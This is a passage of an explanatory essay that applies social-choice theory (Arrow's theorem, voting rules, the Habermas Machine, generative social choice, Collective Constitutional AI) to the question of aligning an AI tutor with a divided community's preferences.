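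*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies this to RLHF and concludes that there is no unique democratic procedure for aligning a model with everyone. Two companies could hire annotators with the same preferences and still end up with different models if they combined those preferences differently. Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that no method that works for every combination of preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide some private matter for themselves.

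Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce this conflict, since one of the statements satisfies both requirements. But Sen's original example does, and it carries over to the tutor. Suppose exactly one child, or neither, will read a disturbing letter from the disputed episode. A strict parent most wants neither child to read it, but would rather their own child read it than the neighbour's. The permissive neighbour most wants the strict parent's child to read it, then their own child, then neither. If each parent decides about their own child, then the neighbour's child reading it beats neither child reading it, which in turn beats the strict parent's child reading it. Yet both parents prefer the strict parent's child reading it to the neighbour's child reading it, so every outcome loses to another.

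Sen's problem arises because both parents have preferences about someone else's child. A district could decide not to count such preferences, but some parents would say they care about these most. The same objection applies to giving separate answers for X and Y.

Arrow's theorem rules out less than it first appears to. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to weaken the independence condition, so that the group's ranking of two options can depend partly on other options. This is a real drawback, but voting can still work, since elections have always violated one or another of Arrow's conditions.

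Using more information than rankings also helps. Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only rankings. Adding up utilities meets versions of all his conditions, provided that everyone's numbers are on a common scale, which is a demanding requirement. If people give their favourite option a 10 and their least favourite a 0, adding a terrible option can change their ratings of the others, so the group's ranking of two options can again depend on an irrelevant third.

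Another option is for the rule to choose a lottery over answers, for instance by drawing a stakeholder at random and using their favourite. Maximal lotteries are a subtler version. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a lottery might be fairer on controversial questions, because any single answer leaves something out. For a school, the objection to leaving pupils' lessons to luck still applies.

The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, where majority vote works well. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends both results to the situation developers face, in which they see only some people's preferences on some questions. With two answers per question and a large enough sample, majority voting comes close to the best achievable result for the whole population. With three or more answers, versions of Arrow's theorem apply. Qiu traces the impossibility to a kind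 of circularity among the possible group rankings, so it can disappear when the available policies rule out that circularity.

Finally, a group can rule out some options without ranking them all. Korinek and Balwit, quoted in aashishreddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, argue that an AI system can follow society's preferences where there is broad consensus, such as on avoiding loss of life, and fall back on basic rights elsewhere. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't help the district much because neither A nor C violates anyone's rights.

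None of this favours a blended persona. A model that received only the town's rankings and produced a group ranking would be subject to Arrow's theorem, just as a voting rule is, and nobody would know which of the theorem's conditions it violated. Mishra more usefully concludes that developers should publish their voting rule with the model's other documentation.

### Voting on whole patterns of behaviour

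A vote on three answers leaves most of the tutor's behaviour unsettled, which was one of the better arguments for a persona. People could instead vote on policies, each of which specifies what the system does in every situation, but there are far too many policies for anyone to rank. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, test their approach on a small problem with 243 situations and six possible actions, and even that has $6^{243}$ policies that never randomise.

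They measure volume instead of counting policies. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. All the possible lists of frequencies form a solid shape in a space with many dimensions, and each policy corresponds to a point in it. If someone has a reward function (a score for each action in each situation), a flat cut through the shape separates the policies that person likes less than a given policy from those they like more. The policy's rank for that person is the share of the volume on the worse side.

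Familiar voting rules then apply. The Borda winner is the policy with the largest total of these shares. A coalition with 40 percent of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer slightly more than 60 percent of the volume to it. Alamdari and colleagues also study a variant of maximin that makes the smallest share as large as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone considers at least as good as about 37 percent of all policies. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) similarly defines a fair compromise between two parties by the share of policies that each considers worse.

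Alamdari and colleagues object to simply adding up reward functions because the total depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which behaviour doesn't reveal. This is the same problem the impartial observer faces. They tested the effect of scale in a simulation where a system can inspect at most one of five warehouses at a time and each stakeholder cares about particular warehouses. They gave stakeholders penalties on randomly different scales and averaged the results over ten runs. With five stakeholders who each cared about one warehouse, inequality on the Gini index, where 0 means perfectly equal, was 0.44 for the sum, 0.29 for maximin, and about 0.02 for both Borda and the smallest-share rule. The sum achieved the highest total reward by almost ignoring one stakeholder.

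This example shows what goes wrong when the scales are meaningless, but not that the sum is unfair when they are meaningful. If one stakeholder really would lose ten times as much from an accident, inspecting their warehouse more often is not obviously a mistake. Volume is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one action into two with the same effect changes the shape and so may change everyone's ranks. This is the problem of option B in another form.

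A language model's policies are much harder to describe than a warehouse inspector's. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) make the problem manageable by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of the response. A short list of numbers is then enough to describe a model's effect on everyone's welfare, and the designer can choose the best list subject to explicit limits, such as a minimum level of welfare for each person.

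Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted preferences for 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, and calculated what different rules would do. Under the utilitarian sum, some people did worse than if the model had picked responses at random. The same happened with a lottery that gave each person an equal chance of deciding. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Imposing a floor is mathematically equivalent to maximising a weighted sum in which the people who would otherwise fall below it get extra weight. A district could publish those weights. They say that this makes the consequences "explicit and contestable", and leave open who should set the floors. Their results describe preferences fitted with 15 features, which surely miss some of what people care about in a history lesson.

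### Which rule do people find fair?

If the choice of rule is a value judgment, it seems reasonable to ask people for theirs. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the utilitarian sum with the Nash product in this way. Participants imagined advising a local health department on three proposals that affected three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives, depending on the version, and participants chose the "best compromise". One scenario had these payoffs:

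| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Maximizing the sum selects proposal two, while maximizing the product selects proposal three. But maximizing the product doesn't always protect the worst-off group. If proposal two gave group 1 a benefit of 14 instead of 1, its product would be 142,814 and it would win. Maximin would still select proposal three as long as group 1 got less than 51 from proposal two.

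Moore and colleagues found that the rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios (0.8 percent) when payoffs could only be 1, 51 or 101. The rate rose to 17 percent when payoffs could take any value from 1 to 101. In three existing datasets about moral judgments, it ranged from 0.7 to 15 percent.

For the main test, Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which the rules disagreed. They collected 216 responses in each of four conditions, with 102 participants per condition. Participants saw a chart in which the option with the largest sum had the largest area, a chart in which the option with the largest product had the largest volume, both charts, or neither. The researchers also gave the scenarios to GPT-4, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts.

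| Condition | People choosing the product's option | People choosing the sum's option | GPT-4 choosing the product's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 83% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 93% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 90% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% | 88% |

People clearly preferred the product's option. Support for it was highest in the area chart condition, even though that chart should have nudged people towards the sum. The pattern held with the wider range of payoffs, and people also preferred the product to maximin when the two disagreed.

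GPT-4 never chose the sum's option in these scenarios. It also differed from people in scenarios where the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal. People chose that proposal 64 to 76 percent of the time with a chart and 42 percent without one. GPT-4 chose it 65 percent of the time with the description of the product and 40 to 45 percent in the other conditions. Random guessing would give 33 percent. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic well enough when asked which proposal had the greatest area or volume, so its agreement with people in the first set of scenarios may not mean that it was judging compromises as they did. It did better on the scenarios with more varied payoffs, which makes the low rates harder to interpret.

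The human results also call for caution. All the participants were American crowdworkers who had passed a chart-reading test, which only 646 of 3,239 applicants did. Without charts, people weren't much better than chance at finding the proposal that both rules favoured, probably because many struggled with the numbers. The study also can't distinguish the product from every rival rule, because a sum with a moderate penalty for inequality picked the same proposals in every scenario Moore and colleagues analysed. The safest reading is that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, which a plain sum ignores. Finally, nobody in these scenarios had a conviction at stake, and parents in X might feel differently about giving up A than about a longer wait for the doctor.

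No one seems to have directly replicated the study, which used a GPT-4 model from 2023. Later experiments on related questions suggest that models' judgments about compromise depend on the setting. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which directly harming one person could help several. The models found the harm more acceptable when they discussed the dilemma in pairs or threes than when they responded alone. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The models' shift seemed to come instead from weaker adherence to moral rules or from greater impartiality.

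In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents built on Llama-3.3-70B made joint decisions. They gave less weight to their partners' preferences than people did, and were more likely to compromise when it increased their own rewards. This result comes from only one model, but it is a reason to write down the bargaining rule rather than rely on agents to reach a fair result on their own.

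## The case for simulating each person and then voting

Choosing a tutoring assistant's answers by vote requires ballots on each new question, but the district can't poll a hundred parents every time a pupil asks one. It could instead ask each parent once for a page about their views and have a model predict how that parent would rank the candidate answers to any new question. The district would then count the predicted ballots with a voting rule it had published in advance.

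A model playing a blended persona has to understand a hundred people and also decide between them. In this design, the model only predicts how each person would vote, and a voting rule picks the answer. Each person can check the prediction about them, and anyone can recount the votes. The design also keeps the persona's main advantages, since it covers new questions and can consider answers that no parent suggested. The obvious weakness is that a wrong prediction produces a wrong vote, and the person it represents isn't there to object.

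### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups write a statement they can all endorse. The name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried it on groups of about five people in the United Kingdom, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round takes about 15 minutes:

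1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and samples 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, much smaller model reads one person's opinion and scores the 16 candidates as that person would. It repeats this for every member, which gives one predicted ranking per person.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
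5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four finalists. The people themselves rank these, and the Schulze method picks again.
6. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, the people vote on those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The small model in step 3 is a reward model, and the researchers trained it with the same formula that developers use in RLHF. But its score depends on whose opinion it is given, so it can produce different scores for two people who disagree.

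The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one random member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

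Groups also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But views converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator won, so the cause may be private mediation in general rather than the machine in particular.

To measure how much minorities influenced the group's statement, the researchers used a model that turns text into numbers and placed every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their critiques seem to have increased their influence. However, outside raters saw no difference between the machine and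 the human mediators in whether a statement included the minority's view. People's own positions also moved towards the majority somewhat more often than away from it.

The result most relevant to choosing between a persona and a vote comes from Tessler and colleagues, who removed the machine's components one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Having a model write 16 statements and predicting which ones each person would like was more effective than having it write one good synthesis.

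### Where the minority's protection comes from

The Schulze method itself does nothing for a minority. Suppose the town's hundred stakeholders used the Habermas Machine and one of the 16 candidates was A. If the predictions were right, A would win the simulated election, and sixty of the real people would then vote for it too. Y could hope that the model would not write A, or that Y's critiques would persuade X.

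In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the minority weights in the 2024 experiments are averages. They want a guarantee that holds for every group. They also object to the reason for choosing the Schulze method, which is that near-copies of a statement can't split its vote. If the model writes 99 neutral summaries that voters see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, Schulze in effect treats the 99 as one candidate, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it.

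Their alternative extends the proportional veto core to statements that a model can generate without limit. A coalition $T$ out of $n$ voters blocks a statement if there is some set $S$ of statements that all its members prefer, and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the chance that the model's next statement falls in $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The model gives a neutral summary 99 percent of the time, so a minority of just over 1 percent can block the insult when $\varepsilon$ is zero.

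This gives the generating model a lot of influence over the result. With no margin, Y's forty people can block A only if they prefer more than 60 percent of the model's statements to it. Chooi and colleagues say that voters must find the distribution of statements broadly acceptable, and they suggest, among other options, picking a random voter and having the model write from that person's perspective. This could backfire in the town. If every simulated parent wrote their own favourite, the model would produce A 60 percent of the time and C 40 percent. Y could not block A, since 40 is less than 60, but X could block C, since 60 is more than 40, so the core would contain only A. Y is protected only if some of the simulated parents write compromises.

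Chooi and colleagues prove that the statements no coalition can block always make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of what the model writes. With a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Habermas Machine's 16 samples would therefore include one of these statements at least 81 percent of the time ($1 - 0.9^{16}$). Recognising such a statement is harder, and any method that does so reliably needs a number of samples that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

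In tests on preferences that ChatGPT generated for a range of personas, the Schulze and plurality voting rules sometimes chose statements that sizeable coalitions would have blocked. Language models that directly wrote a common-ground statement did well, which favours blending, but they did significantly worse than the sampling method when the researchers had not tuned them to the population.

### What the designers say now

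In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), several of the machine's designers discuss what it would take to use it in public life and look for unfairness in each of its three parts. The rule is the easiest to fix, because an organiser can replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. The candidate statements are harder to fix. The 2024 version only avoided exact duplicates, so nothing ensured that the 16 statements covered the group's range of opinion.

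The designers worry most about the predictions. A reward model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves, and it needs to be equally accurate for everyone. In the town, unequal accuracy could change the result. Suppose there is a simple vote between A and C, and the model misreads 20 percent of each group. A's expected support is 48 votes from X plus 8 mistaken ones from Y, so A still wins with 56. If the model misreads 20 percent of X but only 2 percent of Y, A's expected support falls to 48.8 votes and C wins, although sixty people oppose it. The designers suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and having the system ask questions when it is unsure.

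They also describe a way to scale up from groups of five. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, agree on a statement at each table, and then repeat the process among clusters of tables. People could inspect the statements at every level. The choice of rule matters even more in this arrangement. If each table had six people from X and four from Y and used a majority rule, A could win at all hundred tables, and Y's view would be absent from the later rounds.

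The designers think school boards are among the places where such a system could be useful soonest. But they intend its statements as proposals for people to revise and then accept or reject, not as binding policy. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue for the same limit on philosophical grounds. They hold that a public has no single will apart from the procedures used to represent it. A predicted consensus can therefore help people find a direction, but it has no authority to settle the matter.

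A tutor cannot easily respect that limit. In the Habermas Machine, real people vote on the finalists before any of them counts as the group's view. But a pupil who asks about the disputed episode gets an answer within seconds, with no real vote to confirm the simulated one.

### A standing jury of reward models

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that does vote on every answer without people present. It replaces the Habermas Machine's written opinions with a compact model of each person. Training first finds a small set of shared components $V$, each of which scores answers on one dimension of what people in the population care about. Person $n$ then needs only a short list of weights $w_n$, and their personal reward model is

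$$R_n = w_n V$$

Suppose two components were enough for the town, one for how fully an answer gives the majority's account and one for how well it covers the dissent. A scores (1, 0), B scores (0.5, 0.9) and C scores (0.6, 1). Someone with weights of (10, 0) then rates A, B and C at 10, 5 and 6, as X does. Weights of (0, 10) give 0, 9 and 10, which are Y's ratings when it strongly dislikes A. A parent with relatives on both sides might have weights of (5, 5), which give 5, 7 and 8, so that parent would vote for C. Real components don't come with labels like these, because training finds whatever dimensions best explain people's choices.

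Sharing components across people greatly reduces computation. To simulate a hundred people, the Habermas Machine's reward model would have to score each of 16 candidates a hundred times. With shared components, the system scores each candidate once per component, and each person's rating is a short weighted sum of those scores. Adding a person also takes little data. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate someone's weights.

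When a prompt arrives, the language model writes a varied set of candidate answers. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the answers, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick the answer the user sees. Because the vote uses only the rankings, it doesn't account for how strongly people feel, even though the reward models produce scores.

Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, because language models tend to write clusters of similar answers and instant runoff is immune to clones. The experiment compares it with plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's method, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests.

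The jurors in the experiment were simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman set their values by hand, as weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. The sixteenth- and twenty-first-century jurors were divided into a majority and a minority camp, and the twentieth-century jurors into two equal camps. The system estimated each juror's weights from their comparisons, and then ordered 86 to 91 percent of pairs of answers as the juror's true weights would. Juries of thirty then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and Freedman repeated each vote with 200 random juries.

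When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With ten jurors from each century, they did so on only one question of three. The table shows whose favourite won most often with these mixed juries, and in what share of the 200 draws.

| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 16th century's (55%) | 16th century's (67%) | 20th century's (66%) | 20th century's (66%) |
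| Marriage | 16th century's (47%) | 16th century's (41%) | 20th century's (70%) | 20th century's (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 16th and 20th centuries' shared favourite (63%) | Same (88%) | Same (93%) | Same (81%) |

The sixteenth-century jurors probably did well under plurality and instant runoff because they were the most alike. On gender equality, their rankings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the twenty-first century and 0.08 for the twentieth. A third of the jury can win if it agrees on a first choice while the other two thirds are split. So the rule Freedman chose to cope with near-duplicate answers also happened to favour the most uniform group.

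The random draw of jurors mattered about as much as the voting rule. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41 percent of draws, so most juries of thirty chose a different answer. A district with a hundred stakeholders could avoid this by putting all of them on the jury, but a company with millions of users would have to draw a sample.

Freedman states clearly that this was a demonstration. It used hand-written values and only three questions, so it shows that the rule can be decisive, but not how often it would be decisive among real people.

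The word "adaptive" in the name refers to keeping the jury up to date. The district could recruit a few new parents each year, estimate their weights on the existing components, and retire jurors after $\omega$ years. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ a year, using older jurors adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the gap between the jury and the current population. For a five-year window, that is at most two years' worth of change. A shorter window would lower this limit but leave fewer jurors. The method also depends on the old components still describing people's values, which they would not do if the town began to argue about something new.

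### Giving each large group a statement

All of these systems end with one winner. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a method for producing a short list of statements that represents a population, so that a large enough group gets its own statement. The method queries a language model in two ways. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how much a particular person would like a particular statement. In a generative query, the model is given a set of people and a number $r$, and tries to write the statement that makes the $r$-th most satisfied of them as satisfied as possible. If $r$ is small, the statement can suit a narrow faction, and if $r$ is everyone, it has to reflect what the whole set has in common.

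To choose $k$ statements for $n$ people, the process finds the statement that best suits some group of $n/k$ people, adds it to the list, sets aside the $n/k$ people who like it most, and repeats with the rest. Suppose the town is choosing two statements and Y strongly dislikes A. The first statement has to suit fifty people. Fifty members of X rate A at 10, while the fiftieth-highest rating for C is only 6, so A goes on the list and fifty members of X are set aside. Ten people from X and forty from Y remain. The lowest rating among them is 0 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so the second statement is C. If the town were choosing only one statement, the process would be the same as the maximin rule and would choose C.

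Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. The process assigns each person to one statement, dividing people among the statements as evenly as possible. Under the condition, no group of at least $n/k$ people can all rate the same statement, on the list or not, at or above a certain level while each rates their own assigned statement below it. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, which no ordinary election can offer.

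*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, shows how models' mistakes weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings are off by at most $\beta$ and generated statements fall short of the best by at most $\delta$, the level in the complaint can shift by up to $2\beta + \delta$. In Fish and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. Even if no error were larger than that average, $2\beta$ would be nearly 1.9 points, so the theorem alone offers fairly weak protection at this level of accuracy.

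The pilot went better than that calculation might suggest, and its results are impressive for a topic as divisive as abortion policy. The researchers asked 100 US residents for their views and reduced those views to five short statements. They then recruited 100 different people, matched them to the statements in equal groups, and asked each person how well their statement captured their view. Eighty-four chose one of the top two ratings, "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose anything below "well".

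The researchers first gave GPT-4o the whole generative query in one prompt. It was good at writing a statement for a given group but seemed to struggle to work out which people could agree with each other, so they used a clustering algorithm for that part. A blended persona has to do both tasks at once, without showing the steps. Newer models may well be better at this.

However, a list of statements doesn't directly determine what the tutor should say. C already contains the majority's account, so giving the pupil both A and C would be much like giving C alone, and sixty people would again get their second choice.

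### Drawing one persona at random

The tutor could also pick from the list by chance. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, built a system that works in this way, although for a different purpose. They wanted a model's output to be as varied as a real population's, for example when it writes a thousand film reviews as training data. If $g_k$ is the description of persona $k$ and $\pi_k$ is its weight, the chance of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

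$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid g_k, x)$$

For each response, the system draws a single persona, with probability $\pi_k$, and writes the whole response as that persona. It never combines two viewpoints in one response, although the sum looks like a blend. The full version also draws an example of real writing to imitate. The method works well for its intended use. On reviews and news articles, it improved one standard measure of similarity to human text by 58 percent over the strongest alternative.

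As a way of making decisions, this is a voting rule known as random dictatorship: draw one voter at random and do what that voter wants. If each persona always gives its group's favourite answer, the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{answer } a) = \sum_{k \,:\, a \text{ is } k\text{'s favourite}} \pi_k$$

With weights of 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y, the tutor gives A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The method does not search for a compromise, and C comes up only because it is Y's first choice. Everybody would give an 8 to answer D, the majority's account with the names of the dead, but D has zero probability because it is nobody's favourite. When Y strongly dislikes A, the lottery gives the town 664 points on average ($0.6 \times 600 + 0.4 \times 760$), while always giving C would yield 760 and always giving D would yield 800.

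Random dictatorship has a claim to fairness, since everyone has an equal chance of deciding and a minority gets its way in proportion to its size. But that equality depends on the weights. Bui and colleagues' system learns them from data and adjusts them to the prompt, so a critic's persona might come up more often for an art-house film because critics write more of those reviews. Such weights reflect who tends to speak about a subject, so in a town where one side writes most of the letters to the newspaper, that side would get more than its share of the answers.

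### When a simulated person is good enough

A simulated representative doesn't need to imitate everything about a person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose that it is faithful if the group reaches an equally good outcome for its members, on average, to the one it would have reached with the person present. They measure the failure to meet this standard as

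$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the real people behave, $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves with representatives in it, $\tau$ is the decision procedure and $\omega$ is the outcome. $Q$ gives the value of the outcome to each member, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. The maximum means that a representative is judged under the least favourable procedure and valuation being considered. It can use different words from the person it represents if the difference doesn't affect the result, but small errors can matter a lot if they build up over several rounds of discussion.

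The standard depends on the voting procedure. In the town, suppose a model correctly predicts that Y's members rank A last but wrongly predicts that they prefer B to C. Under the Schulze method, A still wins every contest by 60 to 40, so the mistake doesn't affect the result. Under the Borda count, C falls from 140 points to 100 while A stays at 120, so the mistake changes the winner from C to A. A district would therefore need to certify its simulated parents again if it switched rules.

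Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea with data from the Habermas Machine. They trained models to simulate participants' critiques, gave the simulated critiques to the mediating model, and compared the revised statements it produced. When the trained models wrote the critiques, the predicted value of the revised statement to participants fell little or not at all, even if every critique in the group was simulated. It fell significantly with models that lacked this training, even if they replaced only one critique. The test simulated only the critiques, not the participants' original opinions, and another model estimated how much participants would have liked the revised statements.

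A second measure points to a gap in the standard. When a simulation replaced only one critique, a judge model found the revised statements about equally similar to the original whichever representative had written that critique. Jarrett and colleagues think this is probably because the mediating model ignores critiques that don't fit with the rest. If a procedure ignores someone, even a poor representative of that person can meet the standard. Under the Schulze method, for example, the district could replace any single parent in Y with random noise and the town would still get A. That parent would hardly feel represented, so a district should also check each prediction against what the person says they want.

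Even an accurate model can only work with what people tell it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models a representative's position as a weighted average of the person's true position and the AI system's default assumption. The more someone reveals, the closer the representative gets to their true position, but revealing more takes effort. Two people whose views lie on the same side of the default tend to leave that effort to each other, while people on opposite sides reveal more to stop each other from pulling the decision away. Chen and colleagues prove that the group's decision never fits its members' preferences better in total than if they had taken part directly, although it can fit some individuals better.

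Equal votes therefore may not give people equal influence. Suppose X's view is at 1, Y's is at −1 and the system's default is at 0.8. A parent from X who writes nothing gets a representative at 0.8, close to their true view. A parent from Y who writes enough for their own view to count for half, with the default making up the rest, gets a representative at −0.1. The two representatives average 0.35, although the parents' true positions average zero. The result favors X even though only the parent from Y wrote anything, and people couldn't tell why from a published voting rule.

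## The case for asking the public to write the principles

The district could also ask the town's parents directly what principles its assistant should follow, keeping the questions general enough that one consultation lasts for years. It would put the most widely supported principles into a constitution and train the model on it. The district would not have to simulate parents, and it would not need a new vote when a pupil asked a new question, because the model would apply the principles to it.

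People can also read principles and argue about them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends constitutions in general on the ground that the public can understand a list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of hired annotators. Parents who will never agree about A and C might still agree about how a tutor should handle such questions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks designers should look for principles that people widely consider fair rather than for the true moral theory. On this view, people may accept a result they dislike if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

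### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles collected from the public. They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company didn't track. Because pilots had attracted a lot of spam, they admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. This filter excluded people who didn't already follow the subject.

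Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Huang and colleagues let people add a statement only after they had cast 30 votes, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They also supplied 21 statements to show newcomers what a usable one looked like. Seven of these came from Anthropic's existing constitution, and a few contradicted each other on purpose. For example, one put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare.

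Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, hateful or unintelligible statements, and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes.

### How Polis measures agreement across groups

Polis groups people who vote alike, because a simple count of votes would have let a large group outvote a small one on every statement. It finds the two dimensions along which people's votes differ most, places everyone on a map with those dimensions, and uses a clustering algorithm to divide them into groups. Here it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

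Each statement $s$ then gets a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose the town's parents vote on three statements and the algorithm correctly identifies X and Y as the groups.

| Statement | X agreeing | Y agreeing | Whole town agreeing | Score |
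|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the majority's account | 95% | 10% | 61% | 0.10 |
| Always mention the main dissent | 55% | 98% | 72% | 0.54 |
| Treat contested history fairly | 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.86 |

The score works like a Nash product with groups in place of people, so Y's forty members count for as much as X's sixty. Huang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.723. With two groups, a statement can reach that only if at least 72.3 percent of each group agrees, and if both groups agree at the same rate, that rate must be at least about 85 percent. Only the third statement in the table passes.

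*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose will govern everybody. This seems half right. Either group, however small, can block a principle, so the process protects Y much better than a plain vote would. But Y can't get its own principle adopted, even with 72 percent of the town behind it. (Generative social choice would give Y a statement of its own, but a single constitution has to suit everyone.) And a minority that doesn't form a cluster has no veto. If five percent of X and five percent of Y are recent immigrants who all object to a statement, the statement can still score 0.90.

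Whether a statement passes can also depend on how many groups the algorithm divides the town into. A statement with 90 percent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four.

Huang and colleagues based the cut-off for public statements on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on a democratic criterion. They counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted texts of similar length so that the comparison would be fair and their unchanged training method would be likely to work. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction to a model, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They considered keeping every statement and using the popular ones more often in training, which would have preserved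 more information from the votes, but decided against it.

### What the public's version changed

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's text put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It mostly described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused on behaviour to avoid. Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public seemed to have come up with nearly all of its principles itself.

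Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. The two models were about equally capable, scoring 72.3 and 72.4 percent on a broad test of knowledge and language, and 85.6 and 85.2 percent on school mathematics. Another test measured whether the models fall back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race.

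People who chatted with both models rated them similarly. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The difference in harm was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. That difference was barely significant, and it isn't clear which model it favours, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

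The researchers also compared each model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The public's constitution didn't move the model towards either side, but it made the model's answers two to three points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The result is strange given that the constitution came from a representative sample of Americans, but many of them probably wanted an impartial assistant more than one that shared their views. A model trained to imitate people's opinions would not have reflected that preference.

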